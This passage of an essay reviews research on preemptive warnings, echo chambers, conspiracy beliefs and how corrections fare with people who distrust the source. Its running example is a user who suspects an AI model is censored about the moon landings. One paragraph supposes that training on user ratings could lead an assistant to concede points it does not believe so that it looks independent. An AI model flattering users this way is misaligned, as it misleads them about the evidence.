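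*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) argues that such a warning can make it rational to give less weight to what the opponents later say. According to Begby, a listener who is justified in believing a speaker is generally also justified in assuming that the speaker has considered a large and representative sample of the evidence. By giving the warning, the speaker presents the opponents' case as one they have already weighed and rejected. Begby also argues that evidence changes people's beliefs less when they expected it. In the Apollo example, the user was 92% sure of hearing a denial, so hearing one couldn't lower their belief from 70% to below about 67%, whatever the error rates.

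Butzer (2024) replies in *Against Evidential Preemption* that the warning affects only when the listener should take the disagreement into account. If a stranger says it is 2 p.m. but warns that others may say 4 p.m., the listener should immediately become less sure that it is 2 p.m. When someone later says 4 p.m., it makes little further difference, because the listener has already allowed for it.

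Butzer then imagines a law professor who says that the Supreme Court was wrong to overturn *Roe v. Wade* and that others will say it was right. A listener may discount disagreement from the regulars in a bar, but could have done so without the warning, because the professor knows more law. If the professor says that *other constitutional law professors* will disagree, the warning defeats itself, because the listener now knows that equally qualified people are divided. In Butzer's view, the warning's force comes entirely from the trust that the listener already has in the speaker.

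Begby has answered with the case of a listener who trusts one expert, Smith, and knows nothing about another, Jones. Smith warns the listener that Jones will disagree and that Jones's testimony will be unreliable. Without the warning, the listener would have found Jones credible. Butzer insists that the listener should still become less confident as soon as Smith reveals that a seemingly credible expert disagrees.

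Butzer seems right about warnings that only forecast disagreement. But he deliberately leaves aside warnings that discredit the opponents themselves, and warnings about chatbots often discredit the chatbot. A podcaster who tells listeners "It will say we landed, because it isn't allowed to say anything else" is making a claim about the assistant, and listeners who believe it will have a different likelihood ratio. Someone might be 70% confident that NASA staged the landings and put the chance of a muzzle at only 10%, whether or not the landings were staged. A denial would lower this person's confidence to about 33%. If the podcaster first persuades them of the 90% and 50% in the example, the same denial lowers it only to 69%.

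The warning reduced the change in the listener's belief by 36 points, which is appropriate if the warning is true. Butzer's diagnosis still applies one step earlier, because whether the reduction is justified depends on whether the listener had good reason to trust the podcaster about AI companies.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that the order in which people receive evidence shouldn't affect what they ought to believe. If two equally good experts each warn against the other, it would be absurd to side with whichever one you met first because of a coin toss. Begby agrees about the coin toss but doubts the general principle. Begby also points out that a speaker can give the same kind of warning after the contrary evidence has arrived, by saying "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?!", which is almost the same as the Apollo user's "You have to say that."

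Butzer answers that a listener who already knew this about the speaker should already have allowed for it. In the worked example, the 90% and 50% already account for all of the user's suspicion, which is why the denial shifts the user's belief by one point when it might have shifted it by almost fifty. A user who then dismisses that one-point shift because "it has to say that" has counted the suspicion twice.

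### Communities that teach distrust

A warning of this kind has more effect when a whole community repeats it. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear other voices, perhaps only because their friends share the same articles. In an *echo chamber*, members hear them but have learned to distrust them. Exposure to what members have missed can burst a bubble, but according to Nguyen, it does nothing in an echo chamber or makes matters worse.

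The possible harm comes from what Nguyen calls a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. A leader predicts that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs, and when they do, members have some reason to trust the leader more. Nguyen's real-life example is Pizzagate, the theory that Democratic politicians ran a child sex-trafficking ring from a Washington pizza restaurant. When a believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered, members of the forum where he had read about the theory decided that he was a paid actor.

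The extra trust that Nguyen describes for a correct prediction should be very small when everybody could have made it. A podcaster who predicts that ChatGPT will defend the moon landings is right, but anyone who believes in the landings would have predicted the same. In the worked example, a denial was slightly more likely if the podcaster was wrong about the moon. Butzer likewise calls it absurd to trust a passer-by more because she predicted that someone would disagree with her. Members of an echo chamber may well trust their leaders more for such predictions, but Bayes' rule hardly supports doing so.

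Nguyen argues that most evidence requires trust, and that people who say "just give them the real evidence" forget how much. His own belief in climate change depends on trusting journalists and the institutions that certify scientists. Even a climatologist who drills ice cores relies on chemists, statisticians and the programmers who wrote the analysis software.

The same is true of the newspapers from 1969. If the user thinks the press helped to hide the hoax, they will expect its silence about Soviet doubts even if the claim is true. Suppose they put the chance of that silence at 60%, where the earlier user put it at 20%. Their belief then falls only to about 63%, compared with 36% for the earlier user. Users therefore differ in what evidence they can check, because each can check a claim only against something they already trust.

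In theory, people can also check whether a source they rely on is consistent, whether its predictions come true and whether others agree with it. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes how this can fail when the source keeps talking. A source that wants to keep its audience can respond to contrary testimony as it appears and attack whoever supports that testimony. In the Apollo case, the podcaster hears about the newspapers and spends the next episode on who owned them.

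Members of an echo chamber need not be stupid or indifferent to the truth. Nguyen notes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to regard most people as corrupt and hostile to the truth. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* argues that where deception is systematic, building an echo chamber may be a person's best defence. Someone who dismisses what a Chinese model writes about Tiananmen and relies on a circle of exiles is reasoning well, and in the same way as the Apollo user. Whether such distrust leads people to the truth depends on whether the source they distrust really is captured, and they can't find that out by examining their own reasoning.

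### Beliefs that absorb counter-evidence

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether conspiracy believers may dismiss evidence as part of the plot. *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* distinguishes between using a conspiracy to explain an event and using one to explain why the evidence points the other way. The Apollo user's two claims roughly fit this distinction. The disputed claim is about who made the moon footage, and the censorship claim is meant to explain why the assistant contradicts it.

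Brian Keeley argued in 1999 that somebody who suspects a conspiracy should expect false evidence against it, because conspirators try to hide what they do. He observed that believers can interpret evidence against a conspiracy as neutral or even as support, and he didn't think that this alone made their theories irrational. *The epistemic predicament of the conspiracy theorist* similarly argues that a person who believes in a powerful, secretive group is rationally committed to expecting fake evidence.

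Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, accepts that believing in a conspiracy justifies some resistance to evidence but denies that it can justify complete resistance. She calls a belief *self-insulated* if the believer uses the conspiracy to dismiss any counter-evidence they could meet in normal circumstances, so that none of it changes the probability they assign to the conspiracy. She finds only two ways this could happen to someone who follows Bayes' rule. Either they are certain of the conspiracy from the start, which cannot be rational, or every possible piece of counter-evidence is exactly as likely with the conspiracy as without it.

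Napolitano argues that the second way works only for theories too vague to predict anything. The claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 "were part of a conspiracy of agents who are trying to hide the truth" is compatible with any discovery. A more specific version says that government officials planted an explosive called nano-thermite in the beams of the Twin Towers. That version explains more, but investigators could find evidence against it, such as too little explosive residue. A believer can always add the investigators to the plot, but would be changing the theory each time just to save it.

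In the worked example, a user who finds that the Soviet Union never disputed the landings may repair their theory by deciding that Moscow was in on the hoax. But they had already allowed for that possibility when they put the chance of Soviet silence at 20%. They can't treat it as near-certain just because they now need it. If they had always believed in a hoax that included Moscow, they should have started below 70%, because a secret shared by two hostile governments is less probable than a secret kept by one.

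The example supports Keeley on a smaller point. In a footnote, Napolitano finds it hard to see how apparent counter-evidence could ever support a conspiracy theory, since the evidence would have to be more likely if the conspiracy were real. A denial meets that requirement whenever 9a − b is greater than 8. Her main argument still holds, because even if a denial raises a user's confidence in the conspiracy by two points, the newspapers can still lower it by thirty.

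Her conclusion also applies to fewer people than the ordinary phrase "conspiracy theorist" suggests. She defines a conspiracy theory by how a person holds it, so two people can share a belief about Apollo and only one of them be irrational in her sense. Anyone who lowered their rating because of the evidence in Costello and colleagues' experiments did not hold a self-insulated belief. The same distinction applies to the censorship claim, since an audit or a leaked instruction could count for or against "This company has told its model to deny a hoax", but "They control everything it could possibly say" is not specific enough to test that way.

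### An adviser who wants to seem unbiased

In the worked example, the assistant doesn't react to the user's suspicion. An adviser who knows that the listener suspects bias may change the advice to look more trustworthy. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that this can leave the advice with no information, even when the adviser is honest and wants exactly what the listener wants.

Morris imagines a social scientist advising a policy maker. She is not racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A racist would also advise against it, so if she gives her real opinion, the policy maker will think her more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong so that the policy maker will listen to her later.

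In the formal model, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the adviser receives a signal that is usually right. A good adviser shares the decision maker's aims, while a bad one always wants to push the decision toward 1. The decision maker hears the advice, acts, learns the truth and then reconsiders how far to trust the adviser, who will advise again.

Whenever the advice carries any information, a bad adviser says 1 more often than a good one, so saying 1 lowers the adviser's reputation *even when 1 turns out to be true*. Suppose that signals are right 75% of the time, that a bad adviser always says 1, and that the decision maker thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is good. When the truth is 1, a good adviser says 1 with probability 75% and a bad one with probability 100%. So if the adviser says 1 and is right, her reputation falls from 50% to about 43%. If she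 had said 0, the decision maker would have been sure that she was good.

If future advice matters enough compared with the present decision, the decision maker gets no honest signal from the adviser. A good adviser is tempted to say 0 whatever she has seen, and the decision maker realises this, so 0 no longer conveys any information. Morris doesn't conclude that decision makers should ignore reputation, because the fear of losing it can make bad advisers more honest, and the decision maker learns something about whom to trust. Either benefit can outweigh the lost information.

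A suspicious user expects a censored assistant to defend the official account, so defending it corresponds to saying 1 in Morris's model. An assistant could try to look independent by conceding that the user has a point about the photographs. But if it would have said so whatever the photographs showed, the concession is not evidence about them, and a user who notices this can no longer learn from the assistant's concessions. Assistants don't plan their careers as Morris's social scientist does, but training on users' ratings could produce the same behaviour if suspicious users give higher marks to answers that partly agree with them.

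According to Morris, an adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake is less likely to shade it. Reputation can also keep her honest if she can prove afterward what information she received, because the listener can then compare her advice with what she knew. A link to an accurate document gives a user only part of that proof, because it confirms one thing the assistant found but doesn't reveal anything it found and didn't mention.

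## Human corrections, distrusted sources and the backfire dispute

In theory, when people believe a source is controlled, its denial can make them slightly more certain of the claim it denies, if they think censorship is much more likely when there is something to hide. For about ten years, many researchers and journalists feared that ordinary corrections also strengthened the beliefs they were meant to correct, and by much more, even among people with no such suspicion. This fear came largely from a few experiments on American students. Most later evidence contradicts it, but hardly any of that evidence comes from people who thought the source of the correction was controlled.

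### Nyhan and Reifler's students

In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler described four experiments they ran in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician encouraged a common mistaken belief. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that then corrected the belief.

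In the first experiment, 130 students read an article, supposedly from the Associated Press, about a speech in which President Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might pass weapons to terrorists. The corrected version added that the official Duelfer Report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and no active production programme before the invasion. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but Saddam "was able to hide or destroy these weapons right before U.S. forces arrived".

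Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who read one. Among the other 97 students, agreement moved in the intended direction, from 22% without the correction to 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' reaction a backfire effect. They thought that people who argue hard against unwelcome news call up reasons for their own view, and may end up with more of those reasons in mind than before.

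They also considered whether conservatives simply distrusted the media. They thought this fitted poorly because people who distrust a source should ignore it, and these students had moved away from the correction. The argument is sound for ordinary distrust. Even someone who thinks the press is captured should become only slightly more certain of their original belief after reading a correction, which could hardly double the rate of agreement.

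The wording of the question may explain more. Students who had just read that inspectors found nothing could reconcile this with the president's speech by supposing that Saddam had hidden the weapons, and the statement gave that explanation. Students who read no correction had nothing to reconcile. There were also so few conservatives that the answers of a handful of people accounted for the difference.

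When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006 with a simpler article and question, the result reversed, and the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The researchers suggested that the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, that conservatives cared less about the issue by then, or that the new wording was less ambiguous. In the same round, a correction about whether tax cuts raise government revenue did backfire among conservatives, while one about President Bush's stem-cell research policy failed among liberals but did not backfire.

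The 197 students in this second round saw the articles attributed to either the *New York Times* or FoxNews.com. If conservatives had rejected the first correction because they thought the press was hostile to them, they should have been more willing to accept one from Fox, but the source made no detectable difference. But each group had so few students that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

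### Larger samples and noisy questions

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire in much larger samples. In an early version of the study, reported by the journalism institute Poynter (2016), they showed 8,100 people corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraq's weapons backfired, and it did not when phrased more simply. The final version covers five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, including polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely. Wood and Porter concluded that none of their corrections could trigger backfire, and that people mostly accept facts even when the facts embarrass their own side.

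In 2020, the psychologist Briony Swire-Thompson and her colleagues proposed a reason why some studies find backfire and others don't. According to a summary of their argument in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, most of the studies that found it had measured each belief with a single question. Answers to single questions vary by chance. Someone may rate a claim 6 out of 10 on Monday and 7 on Friday without having changed their mind, and if they read a correction on Wednesday, the higher rating looks like backfire. Participants may also guess what a study is about and answer accordingly.

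The same group then tested the first explanation. In the two experiments of *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, 388 and 532 people rated 21 false claims twice. Some read corrections between the ratings, and a control group did not. No claim backfired more among people who had read the correction than in the control group. Apparent backfire was most common for the claims with the least reliable ratings, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between reliability and backfire rate. How closely a claim related to people's worldview made no difference.

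Other researchers had worried about a different backfire effect, in which repeating a myth to correct it makes the myth more familiar and so easier to believe. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reran a study that seemed to have found this effect with vaccine myths. The new version asked several questions about each belief, measured beliefs beforehand and tested people again after a week. It did not reproduce the effect.

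By 2020 the dispute was largely settled. Reifler, Wood, Porter and Swire-Thompson co-wrote *The Debunking Handbook 2020* with 18 others. The handbook advises people not to withhold a correction for fear of backfire, because backfire happens "only occasionally". Nyhan himself wrote in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021) that later research and press coverage had exaggerated how general the original finding was, and that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

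### Corrections that fail, fade or cost trust

If corrections usually work, the persistence of false beliefs needs another explanation. Nyhan argues that the improvement often doesn't last, either because it decays or because politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim that people would rather believe. An experiment that measures beliefs only once, right after the correction, can make a short-lived effect look very successful.

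Suppose the Apollo user rates the hoax at 80 on the 0–100 scale and then reads a correction. If the rating rises to 88, and would not have risen anyway, the correction has backfired. If it stays at 80, the correction has failed. If it falls to 60 but is back at 78 a month later, the correction has faded. The rating might also fall to 70 and stay there, but the user might decide that the assistant is a mouthpiece and stop listening to it. The correction has then worked on the disputed claim, but the assistant has lost its influence on everything else.

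Few of the experiments on backfire looked for this last outcome, but there is some evidence of a related harm. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of research on health misinformation, describes findings that fact-checks and media literacy tips can make people more suspicious of true information as well as false. These measures may even do more harm than good for people who had not already seen the misinformation.

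When a user answers a correction with "You have to say that", the assistant can tell that the user distrusts it, but not whether the user's belief in the hoax has strengthened, weakened or stayed the same.

### Whether corrections of false science work

Researchers have also disputed whether corrections work on false scientific claims, such as those about vaccines, climate change and the moon landings. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 205 results from 74 reports, with 60,861 participants. They concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, not successful. The average effect was *d* = 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Here *d* is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings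 vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that this result came from averaging two different quantities. In an invented example, people rate a claim at 30 before hearing any misinformation, 70 after hearing it and 50 after a correction. The *correction effect* is the 20-point drop from 70 to 50. The *misinformation persistence effect* is the 20 points that remain above the original rating of 30. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a minus sign and averaged it with the correction effects, so this correction would score zero even though it undid half of the misinformation's effect.

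A correction that removed only a quarter of the damage would score below zero on this measure. Chan and Albarracín call a negative score "backfiring", a word that usually means people believe a claim more strongly after a correction than just before it. Nobody in this example does, and the correction has partly worked.

In their response, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the calculation. They wanted to measure whether corrections eliminate a false belief, a stricter test than whether corrections reduce it. Only 28% of the experiments reported both quantities, so using just one would have meant discarding many studies. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions. Researchers who study corrections seem to leave ineffective ones unpublished, while researchers who study persistence may leave out cases where little misinformation persisted. The combined results looked more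 balanced.

Even so, the correction effect by itself, not the combined figure, measures how much corrections change beliefs. Chan and Albarracín put it at *d* = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50, though publication bias may well have inflated the estimate. They call the effect small but significant, and say they never suggested corrections had no effect. An earlier meta-analysis of debunking, by a group that included both of them, found effects of 1.14 to 1.33, so false scientific beliefs do seem harder to correct than many others.

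The two sides also disagree about how far the original result misled people. Butler and colleagues concluded that 18 of 52 later papers cited it as evidence that corrections of false science do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín reread the same papers and counted six. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reproduced the main results from the original data and code in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, but found the effect became statistically significant under some other methods of analysis.

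The effect of corrections also varied considerably around the average. In the 2023 analysis, corrections worked better when they were detailed and when the issue was not politically polarised. Vaccine injuries are a polarised issue, so corrections are likely to work less well for a user who suspects an official cover-up of them, whatever that user thinks of the assistant.

### Trustworthiness and expertise

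People often keep using a claim in their reasoning after reading and understanding that it was false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have tested which qualities of a source make its corrections effective. Jimmeka Guillory and Lisa Geraci (2013), in *Correcting erroneous inferences in memory*, had participants read a story about a politician suspected of taking bribes, followed by a correction from one of several sources. Participants relied less on the accusation when the correction came from a trustworthy source, but the source's expertise alone made no difference.

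Ullrich Ecker and Luke Antonio (2021) tested this again in the two experiments of *Can you believe it?* and found the same pattern. Corrections from untrustworthy sources had no effect, however expert the source was. People still relied substantially on the misinformation even after corrections they rated as highly credible.

*Evaluation of a template for countering misinformation* likewise identifies trustworthiness as the main reason corrections from credible sources work better. But in the preregistered experiment in *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, a corrector's expertise, as well as integrity, increased belief in the correction. Expertise may matter more for scientific claims because readers can't easily judge them. The same experiment found corrections more effective when presented as fact-checks than as one side of a scientific disagreement.

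Someone who suspects a source of reporting bias doubts its trustworthiness, roughly as these studies use the term. If Ecker and Antonio's result carries over to machines, a longer and more learned answer will do little to persuade a user with this suspicion, because it demonstrates expertise the user never questioned.

### Labels from distrusted fact-checkers

Ecker and Antonio's finding would suggest that people who distrust fact-checkers ignore them. Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) examined this in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, which combined 21 experiments where a total of 14,133 people judged true and false news posts. Some saw no labels, while others saw warnings from fact-checkers on most of the false posts.

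The labels reduced belief in the false headlines by 27.6% on average, and still reduced it by 12.9% among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least. They reduced willingness to share the headlines by 24.7% on average and by 16.7% among the least trusting.

This is the best evidence that corrections can work on people who distrust the corrector, and it is more impressive because warning labels give hardly any reasons. But participants saw labels on only some posts, so even a wary reader could notice that the fact-checkers didn't condemn everything. A user who asks an assistant only about Apollo sees a single denial, and has nothing to compare it with to judge whether the assistant would have denied the claim even if it were true.

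The strength of people's beliefs may matter too. Many participants were probably seeing the headlines for the first time, whereas the Apollo user has already defended the hoax theory against objections. A low score for trust in fact-checkers can also mean that someone finds them careless or politically slanted, which is a weaker suspicion than thinking their verdicts are worthless.

### Corrections from unexpected speakers

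Another way round distrust is to use a speaker the audience has no reason to suspect. Adam Berinsky (2017) tested this in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* with the rumour that the 2010 American health-care law would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved treatment. Republicans had opposed the law, so a Republican politician had nothing to gain by defending it. When one rejected the rumour, people became more willing to reject it too, whatever their politics.

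The result resembles Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's finding that speakers persuade more when they contradict the bias their listeners expect. *Misinformation and Fact checking*, Nyhan and Reifler's practical advice to journalists, similarly recommends credible sources such as members of the audience's own party. Berinsky also warned that repeating a rumour can strengthen it, so even a well-chosen speaker should restate it as briefly as possible.

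Berinsky's result seems to conflict with Nyhan and Reifler's own experiment, in which putting the Fox name on a correction didn't make it more effective. One difference is that a Republican who defends a Democratic law is plainly going against their own interest, whereas readers can't tell from a news outlet's name at the top of an article that anybody has done so. In the Apollo case, the Soviet Union's failure to dispute the landings is also evidence from a source that went against its own interest.

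### When citing science made a correction worse

Anat Lande-Brenner, Ullrich Ecker and Ruth Mayo found that citing a good source, as writers on misinformation commonly advise, did harm in some circumstances. In their three experiments, reported in *When scientific sources fail to convince* (2026), participants read an invented WhatsApp conversation containing a false claim about COVID-19 vaccines. In one version nobody corrected the claim, in another somebody corrected it without giving a source, and in a third the correction cited a scientific source. Some participants also learned three short prompts that directed their attention to facts and experts without mentioning vaccines.

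The first two experiments, conducted in early 2021 with 287 participants each, used the false claim that the vaccine could cause sterility. Participants rated how likely this was from 1 to 7. The correction that cited science backfired, though the effect was weaker among those who had learned the prompts. The researchers attribute the backfire partly to the uncertainty of that stage of the pandemic.

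Distrust of vaccines is unlikely to be the main cause of the backfire. According to the *Supplementary Materials for When Science Alone Fails to Convince*, 225 people favoured the vaccine and 27 opposed it in the first experiment, and 232 favoured it and 16 opposed it in the second. Most participants already thought the sterility claim improbable, so backfire here meant that people rejected it less firmly, and few can have come to believe it. Perhaps a scientific reference made a wild rumour look like an open scientific question.

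Among participants who favoured the vaccine and read the scientific correction, those given the prompts believed the claim less than those without them, by *d* = 0.63 in the first experiment and 1.12 in the second. The prompts made no such difference when the correction had no source. The pattern in the first experiment disappeared when the researchers excluded the 63 people who had heard the sterility claim before, but the pattern in the second remained after the same exclusion.

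The third experiment, in 2024, is closer to the case of a suspicious user. It included 460 sceptics of COVID-19 vaccines and 515 supporters, and used the false claim that the vaccine causes heart disease. The sceptics' average scores on a combined measure of belief, on which higher scores mean stronger belief, were as follows.

| Version of the conversation | Sceptics without the prompts | Sceptics with the prompts |
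|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.87 | 6.30 |
| Correction without a source | 6.97 | 6.63 |
| Correction citing science | 6.90 | 6.01 |

Without the prompts, sceptics scored 6.90 after the scientific correction and 6.87 with no correction, so the correction failed but didn't backfire. Supporters did respond. On a single question about whether the vaccine causes random heart attacks, their average rating was 2.25 with no correction, 1.94 after the correction without a source and 1.80 after the one that cited science.

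Sceptics who had learned the prompts before reading the scientific correction scored 0.89 points lower than sceptics who read it without the prompts, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Lande-Brenner and colleagues conclude that the prompts specifically strengthen corrections based on science. The results for sceptics support a more modest conclusion, because the prompts were also associated with belief 0.57 points lower when nobody corrected the claim. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on the correction.

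A further analysis added people whose stated view of the vaccine didn't match their answer at an earlier screening. In this larger group of sceptics, the prompts again lowered belief overall, but they did not help the scientific correction significantly more than they helped the other versions. Even with the prompts, belief was not significantly lower after the scientific correction than after no correction. An early version of the paper, *When Science Alone Fails to Convince*, described the prompts as having "consistently reversed" the bad outcomes. The published version changes this to "attenuated", which fits the results better.

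Still, the prompts changed the answers of people who typically distrust science, and did so without arguing about vaccines, which is unusual. They also reflect an idea from Mayo's earlier review, *Trust or distrust?*, in which she argues that neither trust nor distrust is the right frame of mind for dealing with disinformation. Distrust makes people more likely to reject what they are told, which protects them from falsehoods but can also lead them to reject a sound correction.

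Citing research has worked well in other settings. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes a study in which trainee teachers read refutations of popular myths about the brain. The texts were identical except that one cited research in educational psychology and the other cited the experience of fellow teachers. The text that cited research was more effective, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Trainee teachers have little reason to think educational psychologists are hiding something. Rosman, in *How Trust in Science Shapes Belief Updating*, similarly reports from earlier studies that people with high trust in science are more likely to change their beliefs when they read scientific evidence.

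### Why rare backfire doesn't settle the case of a captured source

Wood and Porter's result is an average over thousands of people, so it could hide a small group that reacts differently. Suppose 950 of 1,000 participants lower their belief in a claim by 10 points after a correction, while the 50 who think someone controls the source raise theirs by 5. The average still falls by more than 9 points. To detect the smaller group, researchers would have to ask participants beforehand whether they think someone controls the source, then analyse those who do separately.

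Political identity is a poor proxy for whether someone thinks a source can speak freely. A conservative who reads that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction may dislike the news and still assume that the reporter is free to print whatever the inspectors found. In Nyhan and Reifler's account, people argue against a correction because they want to protect a belief. Someone who thinks a source is controlled can dismiss its denial without that motive, because they already consider the denial uninformative.

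In most experiments that measured distrust, corrections lost some or all of their effect when people distrusted the source. Martel and Rand's least trusting participants responded about half as much as the average participant, and corrections from Ecker and Antonio's untrustworthy sources had no effect. Neither result is backfire, and both are roughly what probability theory predicts for a distrusted source. On this evidence, an assistant's correction is much more likely to fail with a suspicious user than to strengthen the user's belief in the disputed claim.

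The effect on the censorship claim is harder to predict from this research, because the experiments measured beliefs about weapons, taxes or vaccines and seldom measured whether people then thought the corrector was under orders. A correction could weaken a mistaken belief about vaccines and still strengthen suspicion of the corrector. Most of the experiments also ended after one message, whereas a user can reply to an assistant, which may then repeat its denial or offer something the user can check. Later experiments with AI dialogues are better suited to studying that difference.

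Participants in the backfire experiments usually saw a false claim without any accusation against the people who would correct it. Outside the laboratory, false claims often come with such accusations. Zhang (2026), in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, describes accusations of censorship as an increasingly common persuasive strategy in health misinformation, often as part of a "persecuted hero narrative". Someone who learns about a supposed vaccine injury this way has already been told why the authorities will deny it.

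## Inoculation, and users who were warned against the corrector

A podcaster who explains in advance why the authorities will deny a story is doing something close to *inoculation*, a method that psychologists developed to make beliefs resistant to persuasion. People first hear that somebody will try to change their minds, then read a weakened version of the argument along with a refutation. Researchers now use it mostly against misinformation, but it can also protect false beliefs and teach people to resist an assistant's corrections.

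### McGuire's weakened arguments

The psychologist William McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, studied beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He reasoned that people protect such beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them, so they are confident but have no defences, like someone raised in a germ-free environment. Giving them more reasons for brushing their teeth doesn't help, because the reasons seem obvious and get little attention. A weakened objection shows them that the belief is vulnerable and prompts them to prepare a defence, whereas a full-strength objection might change their minds.

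McGuire tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using messages of about 600 words on four health beliefs. A supportive message gave two reasons for the belief. A refutation mentioned two objections and answered them in detail. An attack developed two objections at length, either the ones a student had already seen refuted or two new ones. Students then rated each belief from 1 to 15. When the supportive message or refutation came before the attack, the average ratings were as follows.

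| What students read, in order | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Support, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation, then attack with the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack with new objections | 9.96 |
| Refutation and support, then attack with new objections | 11.25 |

A refutation alone preserved nearly all of the belief against the objections it answered, but did not protect it against new ones. Two earlier studies had found good protection against new objections too, but they left two days or a week between the defence and the attack. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their own reasons for a belief they have never had to defend.

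*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students. The attack came two to seven days after the first essay. On the same 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read a refutation, compared with 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. Part of this advantage arises because the inoculated students had the lowest ratings before the attack. They ended at 11.51, which was 0.6 points higher than the 10.91 of students who had read nothing.

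A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 inoculation studies with more than 10,000 participants in total. The effects that Fransen and colleagues quote from it amount to about *d* = 0.4 compared with no treatment and 0.2 compared with supporting arguments. According to *Inoculation Theory Quick Look* (Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues, 2020), a briefing for the US military, the meta-analysis found that inoculation also protected against new objections, and this protection began to fade after about 13 days.

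Modern treatments have two parts. A *forewarning* that someone will attack their belief motivates people to defend it, and an advance refutation gives them an answer to the attack. Compton and Ivanov (2012) found that the forewarning may produce most of the feeling of threat. But in Banas and Rains's analysis, a greater feeling of threat did not produce more resistance, though flaws in the underlying studies could explain this.

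### Inoculating against a claim or a technique

A teacher could inoculate pupils against the Apollo hoax theory by telling them that a video will soon point to the waving flag and explaining the rod before they see it. Van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, tested this method on climate change with more than 2,000 people. Participants guessed on average that 70% of scientists agree that humans are warming the climate, according to an article published by the Pulitzer Center. Their estimates rose when they learned that the figure was 97%, but a claim that 31,000 American scientists had signed a petition disputing this erased the increase. When the researchers first warned participants about this kind of falsehood, the estimate still rose to about 84%.

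Because nobody can refute every false claim in advance, van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek and their colleagues also teach people to recognise techniques that many false claims share. In their online game *Bad News*, players act as someone who spreads misinformation. Scimex's *Could an online game help to discern fake news from real?* reports that playing it for 15 minutes increased resistance to false stories that had gone viral. *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024) found that such a game also helps against misinformation from publishers on the player's own political side. This matters for suspicious users, who may rely on a podcaster because he seems to be on their side.

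Short videos can reach more people than a game. Newsweek describes an experiment that used YouTube's advertising slots to show some people a video about manipulation techniques and others a video about freezer burn. Eighteen hours later, the first group was 5 to 10 percent better at recognising the techniques. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports on a 19-second video that researchers showed to 375,597 Instagram users in Britain. Among the 806 people who answered a quiz, those who had seen the video were 21 percentage points better at identifying manipulation in a headline, and the benefit lasted five months.

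Fransen and colleagues point out that recognising a manipulative message doesn't necessarily stop it from influencing what people believe. Lessons about manipulation techniques also don't give people reasons to hold the belief under attack. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) found some support for this concern when they warned people about dubious experts on climate change and genetically modified food. The warning made participants less likely to click on unreliable headlines, but it didn't stop misinformation from affecting their beliefs.

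### Whether people become more discerning or only more suspicious

Suppose someone rejects five of ten false headlines and two of ten true ones before playing a game. If they reject eight false headlines afterwards and still only two true ones, they have become better at telling true from false. If they instead reject eight false headlines and five true ones, they have only become more willing to call headlines false. A study that measured only responses to the false headlines would report the same success in both cases.

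Signal detection theory, a statistical method, separates the two outcomes by measuring *discrimination*, a person's ability to tell the two kinds of item apart, and *response bias*, their general tendency to give one answer. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* gives the example of a radar operator who must decide whether a blip is a plane or static. An operator who calls every blip a plane will miss no planes, but has not become any better at telling them from static.

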